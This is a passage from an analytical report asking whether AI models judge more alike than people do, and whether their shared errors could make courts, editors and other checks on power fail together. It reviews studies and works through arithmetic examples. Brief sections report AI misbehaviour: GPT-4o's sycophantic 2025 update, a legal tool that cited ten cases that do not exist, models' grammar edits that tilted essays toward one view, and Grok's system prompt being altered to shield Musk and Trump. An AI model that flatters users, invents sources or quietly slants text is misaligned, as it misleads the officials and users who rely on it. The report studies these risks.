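These experiments compare models with judges who work alone. They can't show what happens when a judge consults a model before deciding, or how alike different companies' models are.

### Randomness by design

A public body might deliberately introduce randomness to keep some variety in its decisions without relying on officials' moods and prejudices. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose this for jobs, medical treatment and other things that more people deserve than can have. They build on the philosopher John Broome's view that people with weaker claims should still get some chance. In a weighted lottery for a single kidney, three people with claims of strength 5, 3 and 2 would have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. When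 many decision-makers hold separate lotteries, fewer people are turned down by all of them because of one error in an algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that fairness requires weighted lotteries when claims are unequal. They point out that Broome gives no argument for this, and they think fairness might instead require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim.

Using a lottery to decide cases would be a bad idea for checks on power. A minister has no partial claim to have an unlawful order upheld, and a citizen shouldn't lose a case by chance. It makes more sense to randomize who examines an order and what help they get.

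Suppose five offices share a model that misses 5% of unlawful orders. Each office randomly chooses one order in five for people to review without the model, and these reviewers miss 10% of the unlawful ones. If each office chooses its orders separately, the chance that all five miss an unlawful order falls from 5% to about 1.9%. If all five review the same orders, it falls only to 4%, because they all still rely on the model for the other 80%.

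The rate at which all five offices fail together hardly depends on whether the human reviewers fail independently. Even if they all missed the same orders, the rate would rise only to about 2%, because several offices seldom draw the same order. It depends more on whether the reviewers miss the same orders as the model. If they missed half of the orders the model missed, the rate would be about 3%.

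The reviewers would need enough time and practice to judge an order unaided. The minister also mustn't learn the result of the draw in advance or be able to rig it.

An office could instead choose at random among several AI models for each order. Jain and colleagues note that equally accurate models can reach different decisions about the same person, so choosing at random could preserve some variety with little loss of accuracy. But it would protect people only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

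## Are AI models' judgments more alike than people's?

Several groups of researchers have compared AI models' judgments with one another, and some have also compared them with people's. They usually find that the models' judgments are more alike than the people's, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how they measure it.

Two readers may make the same choice on a question with no right answer, such as which page of a file deserves attention, or the same mistake on a question that has one. Either kind of similarity can lead checks on power to fail together.

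### Which sentences matter

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared models with people who did not know they would be studied. Both researchers work for Glasp, and one runs its website, where readers highlight passages in web pages. They took 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes on 120 documents, then asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank every sentence in each document by importance and kept the top fifth of each ranking.

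In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model chooses 14. Two readers have about 4.1 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, have about 8.7. Some of this overlap comes only from the sentences' position and length. For example, two readers who both tend to mark short sentences near the start will often agree, whatever those sentences say. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap expected from position and length alone. The excess agreement is the remaining overlap as a share of the sentences chosen. The median was 0.093 across the 153 pairs of models, compared with 0.040 for two readers. That is about 1.3 extra shared sentences out of 14 for the models and 0.6 for the readers.

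Some pairs of models were much more alike than others. Of the 153 pairs, 99 were clearly above the human figure and 28 were below it. The median was 0.041 for pairs of small models, almost the same as for people, and 0.164 for pairs of the most advanced models. Agreement was typically 0.056 between models from 2024 and 0.178 between models from 2026. But the newer models in the sample were also more advanced and more often proprietary, so it isn't possible to tell from these data which difference matters. Four OpenAI models that the researchers added later, released within a few months of one another, showed no steady rise in agreement.

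Agreement between GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 5's answers was 0.203, twice the agreement between the older GPT-4o's own answers when the researchers asked it the same thing again. An office that consults a second company's model may therefore gain very little variety in judgment.

The size of the gap between models and readers is less certain than its direction. Each model's list contained its top 14 choices, but a reader who had highlighted 21 sentences had seven removed at random, possibly including the ones that mattered most to them. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe put GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 through the same procedure, the gap between this pair and the readers halved, from 0.163 to 0.082.

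The models had also all received the same instruction, while the readers had none. When the researchers asked a model to predict what readers would highlight, instead of choosing the important sentences, its agreement with its earlier answers fell to 39% of the usual level. A judge who asks an AI model whether an order is lawful and a reporter who asks one whether the order is newsworthy may therefore get more varied answers than this experiment suggests.

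The researchers' link to the platform matters mainly because they rely on the company's statement that readers rarely see one another's highlights. If readers often saw them, they would have copied some, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

A check depends on someone noticing the one damning sentence. Two human readers together choose about 24 of the 70 sentences, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 together choose about 19. The sentences that only models chose were also closer to the start of the document than those that only human readers chose, by about 12% of its length. This shared preference for earlier sentences matters because a minister who knew about it could put an order to audit opposition donors near the end of the file.

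### What counts as reasonable

The law often requires people to act reasonably without saying exactly what that means. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models from six companies 25 questions of this kind, such as how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take. About half the people gave the number they thought legally reasonable and the rest gave their ideal, so the comparison with the models uses about 250 people's answers. Each model answered every question 20 times.

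The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the people's, but they usually varied less. The researchers report the typical distance from the median answer for 22 of the questions. The models' distance was smaller on 13, larger on five and the same on four. Nearly all the models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home, and at least half of their answers priced a permit to demonstrate in a park at exactly $50. The models varied more on a question about the detention of immigrants, where the typical distance was 60 days for the models and 8 for the people.

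The models' answers also tended to favor the government and companies.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
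| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

The models set lower prices for protest permits than the people did, which favors protesters over the city. This is only preliminary evidence that the models lean that way. The researchers did not design the questions to detect a lean, and they did not ask participants about their politics, so the participants may have been unusually wary of the government.

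Some of the models' answers also look like rules they had learned. US law gives the government 90 days to deport someone once a removal order is final, and many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. A model that repeats these numbers may be more accurate about the law than most survey participants. But checking power sometimes means judging whether a rule gives the government too much of it, and a model that treats the existing rule as reasonable by definition would be little help.

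### Why a shared lean toward the government matters

An unlawful order will probably reach someone who objects if some advisers trust the government too much and others too little. But if they all trust it too much, most of their mistakes will be missed abuses, so each check will fail more often. That alone makes it more likely that every check fails.

The traffic stop question shows how large the effect can be. At least half of the people answered 12 minutes or less, so at most half would accept a policy of 15-minute stops. If five people chosen at random judged the policy independently, all five would accept it at most about 3% of the time. At least three-quarters of the models' answers were 15 minutes or more, so five answers chosen at random would all be consistent with the policy at least about 24% of the time. Any correlation between the five answers would raise that chance further.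 The same arithmetic applies to orders that are abuses of power, though a 15-minute stop hardly is one.

A lean toward the government also differs from party loyalty, which makes judges from opposite parties lenient toward different presidents. A model that favored whoever was in power would be too trusting under every president. Patel and colleagues did not test whether the lean depends on who governs. A simple test would be to name different governments in otherwise identical questions.

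### The outcome that every forecaster shares

The widest reported gap between models and people comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which hardly changed after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick.

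The two figures are not comparable. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Everyone who forecasts the same question shares its outcome, so their errors are correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated.

Suppose the answer to half the questions is yes. Two forecasters who know nothing about the questions independently guess probabilities that average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both errors are close to −0.5 when the answer is yes and +0.5 when it is no. The outcomes add 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors and the guesses add only 0.01, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96. By this measure, the forecasters look more alike than Spiro's models, even though their guesses are independent.

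The problem is smaller for forecasters with some skill, but it remains. Suppose two forecasters give an average forecast of 65% on questions that turn out yes and 35% on questions that turn out no, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in each case, and nothing else links their forecasts. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.75, and their Brier score (average squared error) is 0.16. Spiro's models scored between 0.16 and 0.18. If the forecasters instead average 70% and 30%, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation is 0.5 and their Brier score is 0.18.

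A correlation of 0.77 could therefore mean that the models' forecasts have a good deal in common, or almost nothing beyond some forecasting skill. Comparing the models with people would require calculating the correlation in the same way for individual human forecasts on the same questions.

A better measure holds the truth fixed, for example by looking separately at questions that turned out yes and those that turned out no. The mathematical analysis in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) defines the correlation between a person's errors and a model's this way. On real forecasting and social science questions, the paper found that people's and models' errors were positively correlated. Telling a model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. A model's judgment is therefore less independent of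 a person's than its separate origin might suggest.

Models may have learned some of their mistakes from people. Spiro compared five subject areas and found that models overestimated the chance of a yes most in the areas where human forecasters had done so before ChatGPT existed. In technology, both were about 25 percentage points too high. The correlation across the five areas was 0.87, but five areas is a small sample, and both averages seem to be based on largely the same questions. If unusually many of the technology questions resolved to no by chance, people and models would both look biased toward yes.

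Models could also resemble one another because they draw on the same human forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that forecasting websites publish their users' predictions, which can end up in a model's training data or search results. Simple copying can't explain Spiro's results, though, because the Metaculus community's forecasts were much better than the models'. Its Brier score was 0.084, about half that of the models (lower is better).

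Other evidence suggests that AI models do not all make the same judgments. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which covers 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, concludes that a group of models forecasts best when its members are both accurate and weakly correlated. Choosing members that way would help little if all models made the same errors.

The same statistical problem affects questions whose answers are numbers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small open models to estimate quantities that ranged from extremely small to astronomically large. Every model pulled its estimates toward about a million, so they all overestimated very small quantities and underestimated very large ones. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83 across the questions. The correlation fell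 to between 0.60 and 0.69 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme quantities or removed this pull.

Much of the agreement remained after the correction. As a result, averaging the answers of thirty copies of one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. However, the experiment included no people, and people also tend to pull their estimates toward the middle.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

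Differences in difficulty between questions can also make unrelated judges look connected. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, while on the other half each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each model is still right 80% of the time overall, but both are now wrong on 8% of the questions. A researcher who looked only at their overall accuracy would conclude that they fail together twice as often as independent models would.

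Jo and colleagues used this point to re-examine two earlier measurements of monoculture. They borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Once they accounted for both, most of the excess agreement among their 72 models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The result also depends on which models the researcher includes, because a weakness that similar models share can look like a hard question. Jo and colleagues showed this with 57 programs they had trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which all combine many simple decision trees, so they should make similar mistakes. But their mistakes looked uncorrelated until the researchers added other kinds of programs to the comparison.

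Jo and colleagues also proved that statistics alone cannot determine how much agreement is excess. If a researcher allows for enough hidden factors, such as difficulty, subject and style of question, those factors can account for any pattern of agreement, leaving no excess. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, which kinds of agreement to expect. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable baselines and either trusting a result only if it holds under all of them or explaining why it changes.

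When the researchers followed their own advice, they did not always get a clear answer. They could not tell whether the 72 models were independent or too similar for the data to show it. They also tested 451 mostly open models on 11,994 harder questions. These models formed two clusters, which matched the models' developers better than the subjects they were good at. The researchers concluded that this collection contained some monoculture.

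The right baseline for checks on power depends on the purpose of the comparison. A measure of how safe people are should count all joint failures, because the minister in the tax case benefits whenever every check fails, whether the order was hard to judge or the checks had the same flaw. Allowing for how hard each order is to judge helps to find the remedy, because a different model may catch mistakes peculiar to one model but will be much less useful against an order that every model finds hard.

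To compare AI models with people, researchers should count how often the members of each group fail together on the same questions. They should not subtract a separate estimate of difficulty for each group, because that would hide questions that are easy for people but hard for every model. Critics of AI worry about this kind of shared weakness.

### Copies, colleagues and strangers

In Beaumaster and Schrater's experiments with the card game Hanabi, three copies of a model all misread the same player between 3.5 and 18.6 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Most of this excess came from players who were hard to read. After adjusting for difficulty and for each model's accuracy, copies of the two weakest models failed together no more often than expected. Copies of the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, still failed together 1.66 times as often as expected.

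When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player it had evidence about, the other three copies also misread that player 78% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.4-mini was 41%. Where the models had no evidence, most copies chose whichever convention the instructions listed first. Giving Opus 5.5 much more time to reason weakened that tendency but did not make the copies' other errors less alike.

People also tend to be wrong together. When three people labeled images, they were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. When they judged emotions or forecast world events, the figure was 2.7. The figure for images is higher than that for any of the models in Hanabi, probably because most of the images were easy and people's few mistakes fell on the same ambiguous ones. A raw multiple depends as much on the mix of questions as on who answered them, so the higher figure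 doesn't mean that people are more alike than copies of a model.

The forecasters give a more useful comparison because some of them worked in teams and could see one another's predictions. After adjusting for the difficulty of each question and the accuracy of each forecaster, Beaumaster and Schrater found that two people on the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people on different teams. For groups of three, the ratio was 1.21. Forecasters with the same training were no more alike than those with different training. The teams may have brought together people who already thought alike, so seeing one another's forecasts may not explain the whole effect.

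| Three judges | How often all three are wrong, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 0.92 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.37 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.66 |
| Mixed teams of four Claude models | 1.02 |
| People on the same forecasting team | 1.21 |

The baseline for the models is the rate of shared errors that difficulty and accuracy predict, while for people it is the rate among forecasters on different teams. The tasks also differ, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, copies of the two strongest models shared more errors than human teammates did, while different models from a single company showed no clear excess. People who exchange information also judge more alike than strangers do, as American intelligence agencies did before the Iraq war. Comparing AI models with strangers therefore understates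 how alike the judgments of officials who read the same reports are.

### From individuals to institutions

The evidence that AI models' judgments are more alike than people's is strongest for choices with no right answer. Two research teams, using different tasks and different people, found that answers from several companies' models mostly varied less than answers from unconnected people. The evidence is weaker for mistakes, because none of these researchers gave the same questions to unconnected people and rival companies' models and counted both groups' shared errors in the same way.

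The people in these experiments were also not officials. Patel and colleagues recruited participants through an online survey platform and found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of older, white, male and more educated participants. Many judges and senior editors fit that description. The models may therefore differ less from the officials they would advise than from the public, and the officials may differ less from one another than the participants did.

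Even a perfect comparison of individuals would not settle how alike institutions are, because institutions combine the judgments of several people. Suppose the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.2, and each of two institutions uses the average of nine people's estimates. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each person and keeps what they have in common. In general, if the correlation between two people is ρ and each institution averages m people, the correlation between the institutions' errors is

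mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With nine people in each institution and a ρ of 0.2, the correlation between the two institutions is 0.69. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.59 between single answers from different models, so the two human institutions would be more alike than two offices that each asked a different small model once. Each institution would also be more accurate than its members, because averaging would remove about 70% of the variance in individual members' errors. Two institutions can therefore be highly correlated even when the people in them disagree a great deal.

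Other features of institutions make their judgments less alike. A court hears arguments from both sides, a newspaper looks for stories its rivals have missed, and a committee chair from the opposition has a reason to doubt the minister. The experiments included none of these features. They also measured only models' answers to direct questions from researchers, and the models' mistakes affect checks only to the extent that the people who consult the models adopt them.

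## Does AI advice make the people who use it judge more alike?

A mistake in AI advice can make checks fail together only if officials adopt the tools, consult them on the same questions and follow the answers, and no colleague or appeal court corrects the result. The effect can weaken at each of these steps.

Suppose 60% of officials use the same model, consult it on half of the orders they review, and follow its answer 70% of the time when they do. On average, an official follows the model on 21% of orders, and two officials both follow it on the same order about 4% of the time. If the officials and the model each fail on 10% of orders and nothing else links their mistakes, the correlation between two officials' failures is about 0.04. It doubles to 0.09 if they consult the model on the same half of the orders. If every official consulted it on every order and followed it 70% of the time,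 the correlation would be 0.49.

Officials can agree more often without making more mistakes together. If two officials each judge 80 of 100 orders correctly, and do so independently, they agree on about 68, with both right on 64 and both wrong on 4. If they both follow a model that is right on 90, they agree on all 100. Of the 32 new agreements, 26 are on the right answer, but the number of orders they both get wrong rises from 4 to 10. A study that measured only accuracy would show an improvement, and one that measured only agreement would not show how many of the shared answers were wrong.

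### What judges use AI for

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in four kinds of court, and 112 replied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5% used one daily and another 17% weekly. LawNext puts the margin of error at about nine percentage points, and judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. Only six respondents sat on the courts of appeals.

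Few judges use AI regularly, so two judges rarely rely on it at the same time. If judges adopt the tools independently, both judges would use AI at least weekly in only 5% of pairs. Among respondents, 38% had ever used the most popular tool, the AI research feature of the legal database Westlaw, so both judges would have used it in about 15% of pairs. But how often judges use AI is a poor measure of how many important rulings it affects. A judge who consults a model once a month might do so in a case that tests the government's power.

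The judges mostly used AI for legal research (30%) and for reviewing documents (16%). Of the 110 who answered the question about tasks, five used it to inform decisions and two to make them. Research can still shape a ruling, because a judge may never consider a precedent that the search didn't return. This risk partly predates AI, since many judges searched the same databases before those databases had AI features.

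Judges also may not know how much AI contributes to their work. About 40% said that others in their chambers, such as law clerks, used it for legal research, and a few didn't know whether their staff used it. Lawyers have adopted AI faster than the courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), so a lawyer's brief can carry a model's mistake to a judge who never uses AI. By March 2026 federal judges were increasingly exploring AI for drafting jury instructions and preparing questions for hearings, so the December figures probably understate current use.

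Colleagues can catch fake citations more easily than wrong summaries of real cases. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a clerk who wrote a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited did not exist, which anyone who looked them up would discover. Specialized legal tools are better at preventing fake citations than wrong summaries. A reviewer who asks a similar tool about a case might get the same wrong summary.

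### How far judges follow a risk score

Courts were using simpler prediction tools long before chatbots. A risk score uses facts such as a defendant's age and criminal record to estimate how likely that person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on how these scores affect judges. In the first randomized field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Judges' error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly between cases with and without a score.

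The 70% figure overstates the score's influence, because judges would often have made the same decision without the score. For example, if they would have made the recommended decision 65% of the time anyway, the score changed only about one decision in twenty. In a laboratory study that the review covers, people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

Judges' errors can become less independent even if their error rates don't change. Two judges might each misjudge 20 of 100 defendants both before and after they start seeing scores, while the number of defendants they both misjudge rises from 4 to 12. To detect this, researchers would have to compare different judges' decisions about the same defendants.

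Judges often override risk scores, which limits how alike the scores can make them. After Virginia introduced the scores for sentencing, their influence faded over time. Overriding a score can make a decision better or worse. Virginia's judges tended to depart from the recommendations in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently by making good use of details it lacked. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak sign of risk.

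The human judgments a risk score might replace were not always independent either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges setting bail said they weighed many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a court like that, a risk score would replace one common source of advice with another.

This research is mostly American and covers only a few scoring tools. A chatbot can also explain its answer, respond to a judge's doubts and draft the ruling, so judges may follow it more readily than a score.

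### When several models agree

An official who distrusts one model can ask several. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how 348 people recruited online respond to such advice. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, saw the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, then answered again. The advisers were small prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

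In two of the three tasks, people who saw advice from three advisers were more accurate than those who saw advice from one. People who saw advice from five were not significantly more accurate than those with one. Whether the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows how often people kept a correct first answer when two or all three of their three advisers were wrong.

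| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

It makes sense to trust a unanimous panel if its members err independently. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time all agree on 37% of yes-or-no questions, and they are right on 93% of those. But if they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question and are right on only 70%. Someone who gets one unanimous answer cannot tell which kind of panel gave it. If rival companies' models are as alike as some of the comparisons between them suggest, officials who consult several may trust the models' agreement too much.

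The participants were not officials, and their predictions affected nobody. They also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an official who starts from a model's draft may have no initial answer of their own to stick to.

### When a model helps with the writing

AI can also change what people say by helping them write it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Twenty-seven of the 55 let the model write much of their text. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among these heavy users than among the 45 people without access. The heavy users' essays were also much more alike. These users felt their essays were less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people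 who wrote alone.

The comparison between heavy users and people without access isn't randomized, because participants chose how much to use the model. People with no strong opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them. The other 28 people with access used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. If these 28 were neutral as often as people without access, the increase in neutrality across all 55 people with access would be about 34%, half the reported figure.

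A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and used software to estimate how much each revision changed an essay's meaning. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in many directions. The models' revisions changed it more and in a common direction, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar.

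For example, one student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku to correct the grammar, it removed "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently." The researchers found that the models' edits tended to make the essays more favorable to self-driving cars. If an official's staff used a model to tidy separate memos, the model could likewise tilt them all toward one conclusion.

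This test shows what models do to a text, but not whether its author would accept the changes. Scientific peer review gives some idea of what happens when people leave the writing to a model. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, did not allow reviewers to generate their reviews with AI, but an AI detector classed 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that had each received one human-written review and one AI-generated one. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were a full point higher on average, and those reviews focused less on a paper's clarity and significance.

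Peer review is meant to be a check, with several people judging the same paper separately. If they all leave the judging to lenient models, a bad paper is more likely to get past all of them. Some of the leniency may come from the reviewers, though, because those who put in less effort may be both more generous and more likely to use AI.

### A trial in Pakistan's courts

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest field experiment on judges and AI, which involved 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts in Pakistan. The researchers built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and randomly assigned the judges to three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took the general course without JudgeGPT.

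Training greatly increased use. Judges trained on JudgeGPT logged in about 56 more times than judges without access, compared with about 10 more times for those who took only the general course. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to explain the law, legal procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked it to carry out a decision they seemed to have made already. In another fifth, they delegated more of the judgment itself, for example by asking which decision was right or having the tool write the reasoning with little guidance.

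Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In a typical district, where about 20% of judges had received the tool and training by early 2024, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. If the trained judges alone produced that gain, each resolved about 32% more cases, which seems a lot given that they logged in only about 60 times in forty weeks. Judges volunteered for the program, so courts with many participants may have been improving for other reasons, although Mehmood and colleagues found little sign of different trends before the trial.

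The extra speed did not lead to more appeals. Appeals per thousand resolved cases fell by less than 1%, but this drop was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. It will take years to learn how often higher courts overturn the rulings.

The evidence on writing comes from opinions by 191 to 259 of the judges. Trained judges' opinions contained more text that a detector classed as AI-written, but they were not longer, harder to read or less thorough in citing statutes and precedents. When a GPT model compared each judge's earlier and later opinions, it rated the later ones better 59% of the time for trained judges and 42% of the time for judges without the tool. The difference was only weakly significant, and a GPT model may be biased toward writing that another GPT model helped to produce. But two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they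 agreed with each other. The researchers also found little evidence that the tool changed how judges wrote about gender or religion, though this does not rule out biased decisions.

In their main text, Mehmood and colleagues report no measure of whether the judges' rulings became more alike. This is the most important gap for checks on power, because a tool can make judges faster and more accurate while also making them share more of their remaining mistakes. JudgeGPT could do this through its keyword search, which picks ten passages from about 129,000 rulings and statutes before it answers a question. Judges who ask similar questions will probably get similar passages. The courts will apply the law more consistently if these are the right precedents, but if the search misses a crucial ruling, it may miss it for all of those judges.

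The appeal figures can't settle this either. Other judges in the same court hear these appeals, and some of them may have JudgeGPT too. Litigants who expect a second judge to get the same answer from the same tool have less reason to appeal, even if the answer is wrong.

A follow-up study could directly measure how alike the judges' rulings are. Legal experts could first agree on the correct rulings for a set of case files, and researchers could then give those files to judges from all three groups. The researchers could compare how often two judges with JudgeGPT made the same mistake with how often two judges without it did.

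### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Forecasting websites can also be used to look for AI's influence, because their questions eventually have known answers. Spiro, whose comparison of three models' forecasting errors raised the problem of shared outcomes, also tested whether people on the website Metaculus had adopted the models' errors. The test used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after February 1, 2023.

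The community's forecasts tended to move toward the models' forecasts (correlation 0.20). But people may move toward a model's answer because it is close to the truth and new evidence points the same way. Spiro therefore separated movement toward the actual outcome from movement toward the models. After this adjustment, the community had moved only about 2.3% of the way toward the models' forecasts, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

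This result is weak evidence that AI had no influence. The test would detect a real effect of the estimated size only 23% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a 2.7% movement away from the models to a 7.3% movement toward them, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

A bigger problem is that the second forecast could come as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people had much experience with it. Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025 from GPT-4o and two other models that did not exist in early 2023, so no forecaster could have consulted them. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them. A busy official with no record of beating the model might defer more readily.

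In Spiro's comparison of errors by topic, forecasters' and models' errors already followed a similar pattern before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. If ChatGPT had then spread its errors to forecasters, the correlation should have risen. It fell to −0.28, which seems to count against any influence.

Neither correlation is reliable, because each is based on only five topics. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.87 is then compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.99. That correlation also falls to 0.55 without technology, a topic with only 16 questions before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT, the health average is based on six questions and the technology average on eight. Spiro found that chance could easily explain the change between the two periods.

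If models learned these errors from people, their advice could do harm without making the average official more wrong. Someone with a mistaken view may reconsider after a colleague disagrees. Spiro argues that a model with the same bias would instead confirm the mistake, and that people may trust the confirmation because they think AI is objective. In the tax case, a civil servant who wrongly thought the audit order was lawful might ask a model instead of a skeptical colleague, then pass the order on with more confidence.

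## What changes when one company's update can alter many institutions at once?

When a civil servant asks an AI model whether the audit order is lawful and wrongly gets a yes, the error is accidental, and the minister can't know in advance which orders the model will get wrong. Someone who controls the model could remove that uncertainty. In central steering, one party deliberately changes many institutions' judgments by controlling something they all use. This is the strongest reason to think AI could link checks in a way that differs in kind from ordinary correlation, because the person steering can choose which mistake is made, when, and by which institutions.

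Suppose five checks ask the same model about every order, and each follows its answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. The rest of the time, each judges alone and fails to stop 10% of unlawful orders. If the model is wrong about a random 10% of unlawful orders, all five checks fail to stop about 2% of unlawful orders. But if the minister can arrange for the model to be wrong about one particular order, there is about a 20% chance that all five fail to stop it. The model's other answers stay the same, so measuring its average accuracy would reveal almost nothing about the change.

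This advantage depends heavily on how much officials rely on the model. If each check followed the model on only 21% of orders, as in the earlier example of moderate use, the minister's chance would be about 0.2%.

Judges from opposite parties tend to be lenient toward different presidents. But if they all relied on one AI model, whoever controlled it could mislead judges from both parties about the same presidential order.

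### How fast an update spreads

Ordinary software shows how quickly one company can affect many others. CrowdStrike sells security software to businesses and governments. On July 19, 2024, it released a faulty update that crashed computers running Windows, and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

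In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behavior almost as abruptly. It began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model on a Thursday and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. By Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

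Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the flattery. The company thinks it came from several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including one that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. The company didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

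An update that makes a model flatter its users could reach every institution at once without necessarily making checks fail together. The model might tell a minister's aide that an audit order was lawful and tell an opposition committee chair that the same order was an outrage, so they would still disagree.

The changes to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a clearer political direction. They were changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation. In February 2025, users discovered that someone had briefly blocked Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change.

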